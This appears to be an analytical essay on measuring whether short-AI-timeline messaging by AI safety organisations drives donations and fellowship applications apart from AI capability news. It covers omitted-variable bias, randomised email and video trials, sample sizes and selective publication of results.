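The experiments on AI timelines can rule out AI news as an explanation for their results, but none of them recorded a donation or an application. Although the records of charities, fellowships and funders cover real decisions, new forecasts and new AI models were reaching the same people at the same time, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the forecasts from those of the models.

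### The cases side by side

| Case | Outcome | People observed | Timing against the messages | Strongest rival cause | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Survey | Rating of AI risk | A new group of volunteers each time | Rise began before 2017 and continued to 2024 | A trend already under way | That ChatGPT or any later message started the rise |
| 80,000 Hours | Requests for career advice | Everyone who applied, for any cause | Fastest growth in 2021 and 2022 | Marketing and changes to the website | That ChatGPT or later messages caused the fastest growth |
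| MATS | Fellowship applications | People who completed an application | Large jump by April 2024, in a gap between famous messages | More mentors and a better-known programme | That applications always fall when prominent forecasters lengthen their timelines |
| *AI 2027* video | Views and subscriptions | Anonymous YouTube viewers | Response began on release | A good story, well made | That a near date keeps a video from reaching a mass audience |
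| Large AI safety funders | Money committed | A handful of donors and their advisers | Steep growth in 2025 and 2026, after many messages | Donors' growing wealth | That giving grows only for causes promoted with AI timelines |
| Menon and Zhang's experiment | Worry about job loss | 2,440 American adults | Measured straight after reading | None, for the comparison between dates | A large effect of a nearer date on this worry |

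Capability news is a bigger problem than it appears from the table. It isn't the strongest rival explanation in any row, but AI progress partly caused some of the other rivals, such as donors' wealth and the growth of MATS.

Marketing at 80,000 Hours is the clearest exception. Its staff said in a fundraising post that marketing spending seemed to be the biggest predictor of changes in the time people spent on the website. The site had a record 1.98 million visitors in the last quarter of 2022. 80,000 Hours (2023) was confident that its outreach explained the record better than the heavy press coverage of effective altruism at the time. ChatGPT came out in the same quarter, however, and that comparison doesn't show how much it contributed.

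### How news reaches a donor or an applicant

Suppose an AI company releases a model that can do a week of programming without help. A programmer at a bank tries it and decides that AGI is closer than she thought, so the news has changed her belief directly.

The same release also prompts messages about timelines. Forecasters revise their dates, journalists write about the revisions, and the programmer reads one of the articles a month later. For their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from the length of coding tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company, so almost everything behind the new dates was news about AI.

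Major newspapers' coverage of AI increased after ChatGPT's launch and became more negative, according to an analysis of headlines cited in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). News can also affect how quickly a charity produces messages. In the comments on *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context*, the head of the 80,000 Hours video programme wrote that, given the weight she puts on short timelines, spending more than three months on the average video seems bad to her. If new models shorten her timelines further, she will have a reason to release videos faster.

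News can also change people's behavior without changing their beliefs, for instance by raising the value of AI company employees' shares. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions*, Coefficient Giving now invites people who want to give over $250,000 a year to join its funds for particular causes.

Expected wealth can greatly increase giving, even to causes that nobody promotes with AI timelines. EA Funds reports that Coefficient raised its 2026 support for the global health charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, almost six times the original commitment, mainly because it expects its donors to give more in future. A forecast of AGI by 2030 isn't an obvious reason to give more to these charities. By comparison, Coefficient's AI commitments will roughly triple this year if they reach $1 billion. The two increases aren't strictly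 comparable, since the $175 million was a first commitment for 2026 and not the total for 2025.

Funding may also affect stated priorities. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss report that respondents' ratings of most causes kept rising until 2020 and that many have fallen since. They suggest that the rise and fall in the movement's funding may have contributed.

More money also funds more fellowship places and higher stipends. In a mailing-list advertisement, MATS offered its Summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. For Winter 2027, it offers $19,200 and $24,000. If both programmes last twelve weeks, the stipend has risen by 28%. People who couldn't afford to leave work for the lower stipend might apply for the higher one regardless of their views on timelines, though MATS's alumni survey suggests there aren't many of them.

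A funder's beliefs, like a recruiter's, can draw in people who don't share them. Coefficient staff explain in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that as their timelines shortened, they put more work into finding people to fill gaps in the field, and closed an open call for proposals to make time for it.

Messages don't follow the news exactly. In the August update, Kokotajlo assumed that AI's boost to programmers was doubling every five months, although the Anthropic staff surveys he was using implied about three and a half months. He chose the longer figure partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher. With different colleagues, he might have published a different date after the same news. An analyst could use such differences to isolate a message's effect, but they are small and outsiders rarely see them.

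### The size of the error

Let Y be the number of applications that a fellowship receives in a month, M the amount of short-timeline messaging that month, and N the amount of capability news. A simple model is:

Y = a + bM + cN + e

Here a is the number of applications the fellowship could expect with no messages and no news, b is the effect of one more unit of messaging with the news unchanged, c is the effect of one more unit of news with messaging unchanged, and e stands for everything else. The claim that messages caused people to apply is a claim about b.

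An analyst who can't measure news might compare applications with messages alone. The slope she calculates is Cov(M,Y) / Var(M), where the covariance measures how far messages and applications move together and the variance measures how much messaging varies. But Y contains both bM and cN. If e is unrelated to messages, her slope is therefore:

b + c × Cov(M,N) / Var(M)

*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) derives a more general version that allows for other variables. The second term is the error from leaving out news, and the ratio in it is the amount of extra news that comes with each extra unit of messaging. The error disappears only if news has no effect on applications or is uncorrelated with messages.

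If the true effects are b = 10 and c = 50, and the ratio is 0.8, the analyst will estimate 10 + 50 × 0.8 = 50, five times the true effect of the messages.

It's easier to see where the extra 40 comes from if each month either has a big message or doesn't, and either has big AI news or doesn't. In that case the ratio is just the difference in how common news is between the two kinds of month, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, explains for the general case of two groups. Here are 20 invented months with the same effects as before:

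| | Number of months | Applications per month |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9 | 100 |
| Message only | 1 | 110 |
| News only | 1 | 150 |
| Both | 9 | 160 |

The ten months with a message average 155 applications, and the ten without one average 105. The messages account for only 10 of the 50-application difference. News occurred in nine of the ten message months and one of the others, so anyone comparing the two averages would attribute most of the news's effect to the messages.

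An analyst who studied news and ignored messages would make a much smaller error, estimating that news adds 58 applications when it really adds 50. When two causes usually occur together, ignoring the larger one distorts the estimate for the smaller one much more than the reverse. If messages matter less than AI progress, their effect is therefore harder to measure.

Including news in the analysis removes the error, but the estimate of b then depends almost entirely on two months, the one with only a message and the one with only news. If applications also vary by about 20 a month for unrelated reasons, the estimate has a standard error of about 15, so the analyst would report an effect of 10, give or take 30. She would need about 15 years of similar months to reduce the standard error to 5.

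More applicants per month wouldn't help much to separate messages from capability news, because everyone in a month lives through the same releases and open letters. Strezhnev studies this kind of problem, in which a whole group shares a cause. His example is a study of whether people in counties more exposed to rising seas support climate measures more. Only about a third of the unexplained variation in support was between counties. A confounder shared by a whole county can't account for differences among its residents, so the study's finding was harder to explain away than the original analysis had suggested.

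Strezhnev expresses this with a robustness value, the share of the remaining variation in both the supposed cause and the outcome that a confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero. His correction raised it from 7.4% to 12.7% in the sea-level study. In the 20 invented months, with the same random variation of 20 applications, the value would be 62%. News in this example explains 64% of the variation in messages and 36% of the variation in applications that messages leave unexplained, which is enough to account for four-fifths of the estimate. A high robustness value is therefore reassuring only if a strong confounder is unlikely, and capability news is an obvious candidate here.

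The analyst also has to measure the capability news. If she counts model releases, ChatGPT and GPT-4.1 get equal weight. If she counts newspaper articles about AI, she will include many that report forecasts and warnings, so her count will partly measure messages.

Comparing people instead of months has the same problem. Researchers could ask people whether they had read *AI 2027* and whether they had applied for a fellowship, but people who read long AI scenarios probably also try new models in the week they come out.

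### Two explanations for the same growth

People who think the messages matter can argue that capability news needs interpreting. Someone who sees a chatbot write a decent essay might dismiss it as a toy, or worry about her job. She is much less likely to conclude that AI could escape human control within ten years unless somebody makes the case to her.

Research on climate change offers this view some support. Brulle's *Shifting public opinion on climate change* analysed American concern from 2002 to 2010. The state of the economy and cues from elites had the largest effects, while scientific information had very little effect and extreme weather had none. If a new AI model is like extreme weather in this respect, most people won't treat it as a reason to act until someone they listen to says it is.

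A later analysis weakens the parallel, though. In *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, Carmichael and Brulle covered 2001 to 2013 with a different statistical method and found that weather did influence concern, alongside elite cues and campaigning. The finding about weather changed with a somewhat longer period and a new method. The AI record since ChatGPT covers only four years, so findings based on it could easily change too.

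The opposing view is that capability news alone would have influenced the same people. A programmer who watches an AI do her job can see that something important is happening without reading a forecast. Public opinion also changed, although few members of the public probably read LessWrong or the 80,000 Hours website. Sentience Institute found that Americans were more concerned about AI in 2023 than in 2021, and expected sentient AI sooner. In Switzerland, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared about 1,500 people surveyed in early 2022 with a similar number surveyed in the summer of 2023. Acceptance of AI had fallen for four of the seven kinds of decision in the survey.

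Neither survey shows the effect of capability news without messages. The American interviews began in April 2023, just after the press reported the pause letter, and the Swiss interviews took place after both the letter and the extinction statement. Even people who had never heard of AI safety organisations could have seen their warnings on television.

Whether messages or capability news drove interest in AI safety, we would expect that interest to grow after 2022, so the growth doesn't favor one explanation over the other. Earlier growth is also ambiguous, because it could be attributed to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or to the AI systems of the time.

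Messages and capability news may also have changed decisions only in combination. For example, a man might read in 2022 that AI will soon write working software and think little of it. Two years later he sees it happen, remembers the forecast, believes the rest of it and changes career. He would have seen the AI as just a handy tool if he hadn't read the forecast, and he would have forgotten the forecast if the tool hadn't appeared. Both were necessary, so each was responsible for his whole decision, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage to credit to each. Alexander Berger's account of how he came to accept short timelines at Coefficient is somewhat similar.

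The equation above can't describe such a person, because it assumes that a message adds the same number of applications whether or not there is news. Describing him requires an interaction term between messages and news. Messaging would then have one effect in quiet months and a different one in months with a lot of news.

### Compared with what?

"The effect of messaging" is also incomplete until someone specifies the alternative. Suppose a charity is choosing what to send to 1,000 past donors, and somehow knows what would happen in each case:

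| What the charity sends | Gifts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| An appeal describing the latest AI models, with no date | 50 |
| The same appeal with a forecast of AGI by 2060 | 48 |
| The same appeal with a forecast of AGI by 2030 | 54 |

The 2030 appeal brings in 34 more gifts than sending no appeal, 4 more than the undated appeal and 6 more than the 2060 appeal. A director deciding whether to run a campaign at all needs the comparison with no appeal. A copywriter deciding whether to mention a date needs the comparison with the undated appeal. The comparison with the 2060 appeal helps determine whether donors respond to how near the date is or would respond to any date.

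In Menon and Zhang's experiment, readers of the three texts taken together were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, according to UC Merced. Nearer dates generally didn't add to the concern. People could therefore cite the experiment as evidence that timeline messages work or that they don't, depending on whether they compare all the readers with the control group or compare the dates with each other.

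Saying nothing is the hardest alternative to define outside an experiment, because people can still hear about short timelines elsewhere. If 80,000 Hours had said nothing about AGI in March 2025, its readers could still have read *AI 2027* two weeks later. One organisation's silence therefore probably has less effect than its share of the effect of every organisation staying silent. A charity deciding whether to mention 2030 should consider the effect of its own silence, while a historian asking whether short-timeline messages built the AI safety field should consider the effect of every organisation staying silent.

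Monthly or yearly records can't supply either comparison cleanly. Someone has been publishing short timelines in every month since ChatGPT's release, so an analysis of these records can only compare months with more messaging to months with less. We can use that to estimate what would have happened with no messaging only if the first message has the same effect as the hundredth.

### What surveys of belief can add

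If messages or news affect donations and career choices by changing people's beliefs, surveys should show those beliefs changing at about the time the messages or news appeared. Surveys of people outside the AI safety movement's usual audience are especially useful because those people follow AI news but are less exposed to the movement's appeals.

The best recent example is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in which the same panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

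| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes are small for nine months that included most of the *AI 2027* video's views and the release of many new models. If large donors changed their minds as little as the experts did, greater wealth would explain the growth in AI safety donations better than changed beliefs would, whether those beliefs came from messages or from news. But a few donors give most of the money, and they may have changed their minds far more than the average expert.

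The experts also don't seem to have simply absorbed the movement's message. Their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050, and they gave a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039. That median is much later than 2030, even allowing for the panel's demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost.

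A panel's average can still miss important news that arrives while the survey is open. When this survey opened, the best AI could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so experts who answered in the last week were responding to different news from those who answered in the first.

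Experts change their forecasts only when something surprises them. A release they expected won't change their average forecast, but it could surprise a donor who hadn't been paying attention.

Rethink Priorities compared American adults' worry about AI in early 2025 with their worry in 2023 and 2024. A randomly chosen person from 2025 had a 59% chance of being more worried than one from April 2023, where 50% would mean no change. The chance of being more worried than someone from the summer of 2024 was only 51%. Public worry barely rose in the months before the 80,000 Hours announcement, so rising worry is a poor explanation for any growth in applications or donations over that time.

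The poll also found slightly more worry in June 2023 than in April, since the chance for June was 57%. The extinction statement came out between the two surveys and may have increased worry, but the difference is small, and the June survey was about the statement itself, which may have affected how people answered.

The public's AI timelines are harder to use as evidence than its worry about AI. In Sentience Institute's 2023 surveys, the median American expected AI with "general intelligence" in two years and superintelligence in five. A message about AGI by 2030 would have lengthened the timeline of anyone who believed that. Yet in 2026 the public members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel didn't expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably until 2037, seven years later than the experts did. Many people probably don't have a settled timeline, and their answers depend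 on exactly what they are asked.

An analyst could use expert beliefs as a stand-in for news in the equation, but experts aren't completely independent of the messages. The messages also draw on expert beliefs. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* bases its case on forecasts by experts and superforecasters, so a change in a panel's median forecast can become part of the next message.

Even a little influence from messages to experts would be a serious problem. Suppose expert belief, X, rises by one unit for each unit of news and by k units for each unit of messaging, so that X = N + kM. Putting X into the equation in place of N gives:

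Y = a + (b − ck)M + cX + e

With b = 10 and c = 50 as before, the estimated effect of messages is 5 if k is 0.1 and zero if k is 0.2. If k is 0.3, messages appear to reduce applications. Leaving out news made the effect of messages look five times its true size, and this correction can make it look like zero.

Controlling for applicants' own timeline beliefs would be even worse, because messages are supposed to work by changing those beliefs. Comparing only people who expect the same timeline would remove the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

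Nobody knows how large k is. The machine learning researchers in Field's study hardly changed their opinions after one reading, which suggests that k is small for experts. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* raised its median estimate of the risk sharply in a single evening, which left almost no time for AI news to affect it. Those people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and a panel of people like them would be a poor measure of news.

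## Study designs that could isolate the effect of messages

Researchers who assign messages at random don't need to measure AI news, and charities already test their emails this way. A charity with a long mailing list could start testing emails with AI forecasts within weeks. Career changes are much harder to study, and the largest funders' decisions are even harder.

### Four versions of one email

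Suppose a charity emails its list an appeal that describes the danger of advanced AI and asks for a donation. It adds a paragraph about a recent AI result to a random half of the emails and, in a separate draw, a forecast of AGI by 2030 to a random half. About a quarter of the list gets each of the four versions, which all have the same sender, subject line, warning and request. The charity then counts who donates over the next few months.

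Fundraisers have run simpler versions of this. *The Effect of Effectiveness* (Karlan and Wood, 2014) studied letters from the charity Freedom from Hunger. Every letter told the story of one beneficiary, and some also gave scientific evidence of the programme's impact. The evidence made no difference to how many people gave or how much they gave.

Here are some invented results for the AI appeal:

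| Share who donate | No forecast | Forecast of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| AI result | 2.6% | 3.2% |

The AI result alone adds 0.6 percentage points and the forecast alone adds 0.2. Together they add 1.2, so the interaction is the extra 0.4 points beyond the sum of their separate effects.

The forecast adds 0.2 points to an email without news and 0.6 to an email with news. The average, 0.4, is its main effect, which *Sharpening randomization-based causal inference for 2^2 factorial designs with binary outcomes* (2017) defines alongside the interaction. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) recounts a long argument among statisticians about which effects to estimate. In 1935 Neyman argued that experimenters want the separate effects, which factorial experiments often lack the power to detect. Yates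 replied that only factorial experiments can assess an interaction. A charity choosing the wording of one email needs the separate effect for that email, since it knows whether the email will mention news. Testing whether forecasts and news work only in combination requires the factorial design Yates defended.

The experiment varies only whether an email mentions an AI result. Many people who get the version without it will have seen the news anyway, so the 0.6 points would probably understate the effect of AI news. The charity could repeat the test in quiet months and just after big releases. Each round would give a fair estimate of what the forecast added that month, but differences between rounds could have causes other than the releases.

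Versions can also differ by accident. *The Impact of Impact Information on Donor Behavior* describes a trial in which half of an American relief charity's Thanksgiving emails included a claim about what each dollar achieves. The subject lines were identical, but in 2018 people opened the version with the claim about 5% less often. Email programs may have shown a different preview, or spam filters may have treated the versions differently. Analysts should therefore compare everyone on each list, including people who never opened the email.

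### How many people it takes

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, proposed a sample-size formula simple enough to memorise. For an outcome with two possible values, such as donating or not, it is:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

A study comparing two equal groups needs about n = 16p(1 − p)/d² people in each group, where p is the average of the two groups' rates and d is the difference between them. The factor of 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.5% takes 16 × 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 0.005², or about 14,000 people per group. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.6% takes about 87,500 per group.

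With four versions of the email, the charity can compare everyone who got the forecast with everyone who didn't, so 28,000 people in total are enough to detect an average rise from 2.0% to 2.5%. Detecting the same rise among the emails without news would require 28,000 people across those two versions alone.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that an interaction's standard error is twice that of the main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's, so detecting it equally reliably takes 4², or 16, times as many people. For this email, that would be about 450,000.

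| List | People | Rise from 2.0% to 2.5% (28,000 needed) | Rise from 0.5% to 0.6% (175,000 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours newsletter, end of 2024 | 562,535 | Enough | Enough |
| Relief charity's email, 2018 | 182,594 | Enough | Just enough |
| Past donors in Damgaard and Gravert's deadline study | About 53,000 | Enough | Too few |
| MATS applicants, Summer 2026 | 2,210 | Too few | Too few |
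| Donors to Longview's emerging-technology fund, 2025 | 2,171 | Too few | Too few |

Real response rates can be much lower than 0.5%. *Analysis*, the relief charity's results page, reports that in 2019, 47 of the 39,877 people sent the ordinary email gave through its link, compared with 38 of the same number whose email also included the claim about impact. The true effect could have been anything from a 49% fall to a 27% rise. Detecting a 20% rise from such a low rate would take about 373,000 people per group.

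Applications for advice may be just as rare. 80,000 Hours received about 790 in an average month of 2024, or 0.14% of its newsletter list at the end of that year. Even if a single monthly email had prompted all of those applications, a trial would need about 314,000 people in each group to detect a 20% increase, and the list is too small for two groups of that size.

Effects are easier to detect among people who respond often. If 20% of past donors usually give again, a study would need about 1,100 donors per group to detect a rise to 25%. Longview's 2,171 donors, split into two groups, would be almost enough.

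The charity should also count every gift, however it arrives. In 2018 the relief charity's added claim raised donations through the email link by 163%, but all donations the charity could trace to the same people rose by only 11%, with an interval from a 7% fall to a 32% rise. Some people who used the link might otherwise have given by another route.

The largest funders are too few to study by sending different messages to a mailing list. An experiment could instead have grant evaluators each read one of two real forecasts and then score the same applications. This would show how the forecasts affect evaluators' recommendations, which only partly determine how much a billionaire gives.

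### An invitation to watch a video

A charity can test the effect of a 34-minute video by randomly choosing which people on its mailing list to invite to watch it, even though it can't make them watch. Suppose 30% of those invited watch the video, compared with 5% of the rest, and 1.2% of those invited later apply for a fellowship, compared with 1.0% of the rest. The invitation raised viewing by 25 percentage points and applications by 0.2. If it affected applications only by getting people to watch, the video raised the application rate among people who watched because they were invited by 0.2/25, or 0.8 percentage points.

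*Instrumental Variables* (2014) applies the same method to a trial in which researchers sent a random set of doctors a letter encouraging them to vaccinate patients against flu. About 31% of those doctors' patients got the vaccine, compared with 19% of other patients, and 7.8% went to hospital for flu-related reasons, compared with 9.3%. Dividing the second difference by the first implies that vaccination cut flu-related hospital visits by about 12 percentage points among patients who got it because of the letter.

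That seems implausibly large, since only 9.3% of the patients without a letter went to hospital. The difference in hospital visits was small enough to be due to chance, and dividing multiplied any error in it by about eight. In the video example, dividing would multiply errors by four.

The calculation also assumes that the invitation affects applications only through the video. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) treats this as a strong assumption that researchers must defend case by case. *Labour by Design* (2022) gives the example of using draft lottery numbers to estimate how military service affects earnings. If men with unlucky numbers left the country to avoid the draft, the lottery could have changed their earnings even though they never served.

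An invitation from 80,000 Hours might similarly remind people that the charity gives career advice, and some might apply for it without watching anything. The charity could therefore send the other half an equally attractive invitation to its Grok video. The comparison would then show how the effects of the two invitations differ. To isolate the effect of the date, the charity would need two cuts of the same video, one with years and one without.

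The method also assumes that the invitation doesn't discourage anyone from watching. Even if that's true, the 0.8-point effect applies only to people who watch because of the invitation. The 5% who would have watched anyway may be the keenest potential recruits, and the experiment can't measure how the video affects them.

Detecting the rise from 1.0% to 1.2% would take about 43,500 people per group, and getting 30% of them to watch the video may be unrealistic. Across both years of the relief charity's trial, about 22% of people opened the emails but only 0.5% clicked the link. If an invitation raised viewing by 0.5 percentage points, the same effect on viewers would raise the overall application rate by 0.004 percentage points. Detecting that increase would take almost 100 million people per group. The design makes more sense for paid participants or student groups that can show the video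 at a meeting.

### Publishing in a randomly chosen week

Researchers who can't control who sees a message can still randomise when it appears. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, had small groups of American news outlets write articles on an agreed subject. They chose two consecutive weeks when they expected no major events related to that subject, then flipped a coin to decide which week the outlets would publish. Social media discussion of the policy area rose by about 62.7% of a normal day's volume, according to the paper's abstract.

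AI safety organisations could hold back a set of articles about timelines, choose two weeks, and flip a coin to decide in which week to publish them. They can account for expected model releases when choosing the weeks, and the coin flip makes surprise releases equally likely to fall in the week with the articles or the week without them. But each coin flip counts as a single observation, however many people read the articles.

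80,000 Hours received about 180 advice applications a week in 2024. Lehr's sample-size formula uses 8 instead of 16 for paired data like this. If the difference between neighbouring weeks has a standard deviation of 36 and the articles add 18 applications, the charity would need to randomise 8 × 36² / 18² = 32 pairs of weeks, which would take 64 weeks.

The design can measure only quick responses. Page views of the articles that King and colleagues studied fell by 95.7% between the first day and the sixth, so a week was long enough to separate one publication from the next. But people may take months to decide on a fellowship, and the AI 2027 video got most of its views after its first month. The results would also apply only to quiet weeks. If forecasts work mainly alongside dramatic AI news, a study with this design would show little effect.

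An analyst can use placebo dates to study messages that organisations have already published. She measures how applications changed around the real publication date, then repeats the measurement for 39 weeks in which nobody published a notable message. If the message had no effect, the real change would be unlikely to be the largest of the 40. She should choose the placebo dates before seeing the application data, or she may pick ones that make the message look effective.

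The best-known messages of 2025 are poor candidates for isolating the effect of a message, because each came out within days of a major model release. Newsletters and podcast episodes about timelines may be more useful, because there are many more of them and some must have come out in weeks without a major release.

### Other fields and other languages

A difference-in-differences study can use biosecurity and animal welfare programmes to help estimate how applications to AI safety programmes would have changed without a message. Suppose an AI fellowship grows from 1,000 to 1,500 applications after a message, while a biosecurity fellowship grows from 400 to 480. If both would otherwise have grown by 20%, the AI fellowship would have received 1,200 applications, and something specific to AI explains the other 300.

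Comparing the two fields controls for causes that affect both, such as a weak job market or a larger effective altruism movement. It doesn't control for capability news, which is as specific to AI as the messages are, so either the news or the messages could have led to the 300 applications.

A better comparison group would be people who follow AI closely but rarely hear from AI safety organisations. Applicants to ordinary machine learning courses might be suitable, since an impressive new model should attract people to those courses too. If applications to AI safety fellowships jumped after a message and course applications didn't, capability news would be a weaker explanation for the jump. It couldn't be ruled out, because the same model might make people want to prevent a disaster without making them want to build AI.

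All these comparisons assume that the fields would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Analysts can check this against data from several earlier years. The assumption may not hold for biosecurity, because some people now enter that field out of worry about AI-designed weapons. Switching between fields also exaggerates the difference. If 50 people apply for the AI fellowship instead of the biosecurity one, the difference in applications grows by 100, although the AI fellowship gained only 50.

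Staggered releases separate the effect of a message from the effect of capability news more directly. A charity that plans to dub a video into eight languages could randomly choose four versions to release in March and release the other four in June. If an AI company released a model in April, speakers of all eight languages would hear about it. A difference in donations or career choices between the two groups before June would be evidence that the video had an effect, provided the model attracted about as much attention in each language.

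In a stepped-wedge trial, every group starts without the treatment and gets it at a different time. *Power Analysis for Stepped Wedge Trials with Two Treatments* (2020) covers trials with two treatments, which in this case could be a dated and an undated video. The order in which groups receive the treatments matters a lot, and one of the four designs the paper compares is clearly best for detecting both the main effects and the interaction.

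The number of languages matters more than the number of viewers. With eight languages, the early group of four can be chosen in 70 ways, so it would have the four largest increases by luck only once in 70 draws. With four languages, an early group of two would have the two largest increases by luck once in six draws.

The main problem is that most people who could do a fellowship in Berkeley read English and may have watched the original English video. A charity could avoid this by promoting that video in a random half of 60 cities, and fellowships could ask applicants where they live.

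### When forecasters lengthened their timelines

If short timelines attract applicants, longer ones should attract fewer. Forecasters unintentionally created a test of this in 2025, when Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2028 to around 2030, according to the AI Futures Project. The press covered the change that winter. On 8 January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the new forecast put superintelligence in 2034.

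The published figures can't show whether interest fell. 80,000 Hours has published yearly application totals only up to 2024. MATS had a round open that January, but it had just changed the stage at which it counts applicants, so the total can't be compared directly with those from earlier rounds.

MATS could still get some evidence from the dates on its application forms. The article appeared ten days before the deadline, when applications probably rise anyway, so MATS would need to compare the share of forms started in the last ten days with the same share in earlier rounds. Weekly counts from 80,000 Hours would be easier to use because it doesn't recruit in cohorts.

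Any effect might be very small. Kokotajlo's median moved by two or three years, while in Menon and Zhang's experiment a gap of 34 years made no noticeable difference to worry about job loss. Many applicants won't have heard about the change, and someone who had already left a job because of a 2027 forecast might not return to it after hearing a forecast of 2030. Even if applications held steady, forecast dates could still have influenced people before they applied.

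A fall would also be ambiguous. Kokotajlo lengthened his forecast because AI progress seemed slower than in the scenario, and slower progress could discourage applicants directly. A clean test needs a forecast that changed for a reason other than AI progress. Lifland's move from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 comes close, because it was partly due to a correction to his team's forecasting model, which isn't news about AI capabilities. But he made the change in the same month as the video and Grok 4, and hardly anyone outside the field is likely to have noticed it.

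The forecast dates have since moved earlier again, in April, August and November 2026. If applications fell whenever the dates moved later and rose whenever they moved earlier, the pattern would probably not be a coincidence, but AI progress would still be a good explanation because it caused most of the revisions.

### Friends, fixed places and slow career changes

Even in a randomised experiment, people in the comparison group can hear the message from someone else. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups were moving to sign up content creators to spread warnings about AI. Suppose hearing a dated forecast raises applications by 0.5 percentage points. If everyone in the message group and 40% of the comparison group hear one, the measured difference will be 0.3 points, and the study will need nearly three times as many people to detect it. The study would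 still give a reasonable answer for a charity deciding whether to send one more email.

Friends cause a similar problem when they forward emails. Researchers can reduce it by assigning whole student groups to get the message or not. Such a study needs more people, because members of a group tend to resemble each other. Researchers could also invite most members of some groups, a few members of others and nobody in the rest. Applications from the members they didn't invite would show how far the message spreads. *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (2016) shows what such studies can estimate when one person's invitation affects others in the same group.

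When a program has a fixed number of places, a message can look effective even if it adds nobody to the field. Without a message, for example, a fellowship with 120 places might take 60 people from each half of a mailing list. If a message to one half brings in more strong applicants, the fellowship might take 65 people from that half and 55 from the other. The halves now differ by ten people, but the total is still 120. Applications are a better outcome for such a study to measure, as long as applicants aren't counted as new researchers.

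Career changes are rarer and slower than applications. With 14,000 people per group, a rise from 2.0% to 2.5% means 350 applications instead of 280. If one applicant in 20 later moved into AI safety, there would be 17 or 18 moves in one group and 14 in the other. Detecting a difference between rates that low would take about 288,000 people per group. A career change can also take years, and by the time it happened, many people in the comparison group would have heard short-timeline messages elsewhere.

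Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work in animal advocacy, has shown that career support can be tested in a randomised trial. It randomly chose which of 134 applicants to offer an advice call and which of 321 to offer an online course, then surveyed them six months after they had applied. Its analysis found some encouraging differences between the groups. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant.

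Many people didn't answer the second survey, and more of the non-respondents were in the comparison groups. If the people who answered were doing better than those who didn't, the estimated effect could be too high or too low. The charity therefore also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn between 7.5 and 13 months after they applied. A study of AI messages could do the same after two or three years, using assessors who don't know which message each person received.

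### Honest forecasts and unwelcome results

An experiment could test the effect of different dates without inventing a forecast. 80,000 Hours could email half of its readers one of its own phrases, "by 2030", and the other half another, "within the next decade", with everything else unchanged. It could also quote different parts of one forecast, such as the 25% date (2039) and the median (2050) from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Both versions would be true, but they would differ in the stated probability as well as the year. If the forecasters changed their minds during the test, the charity would have to stop and update the email.

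False claims might well raise more money at first. The relief charity's 2018 email, the version that raised donations through the link by 163%, made the very unrealistic claim that $10 had supported a family of five for a year. The researchers suspected that such a claim might make people distrust more realistic figures the following year, but they had too few donations to tell. An AI charity that exaggerated a date could lose donors' trust in the same way.

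Messages about short AI timelines can also lead people to make decisions that are hard to reverse. A charity could limit the harm by inviting people to an advice call instead of urging them to leave a degree program. It should also link to forecasts of longer timelines in the message.

Organisations that test their messages have reasons not to publish the results. A charity that has spent a year warning of AGI by 2030 won't want to announce that mentioning the date has no effect, and one that finds it doubles donations may not want to seem manipulative. 80,000 Hours considered not publishing its review of 2023 to mid-2025, partly because it wasn't raising money. It published a short version, which it acknowledged was "more positively framed than it otherwise would be". It deserves credit for saying so and for including figures that make its claims easier to question. The write-ups of some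 earlier advert and message tests for 80,000 Hours are private.

Selective publication distorts the evidence most when studies are small. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* gives the example of a study with a 10% chance of detecting a real effect. When such a study finds a significant result, its estimate is on average more than three times the true effect. If charities ran many small tests and published only the successes, giving near dates in messages would seem to have a far larger effect than it does.

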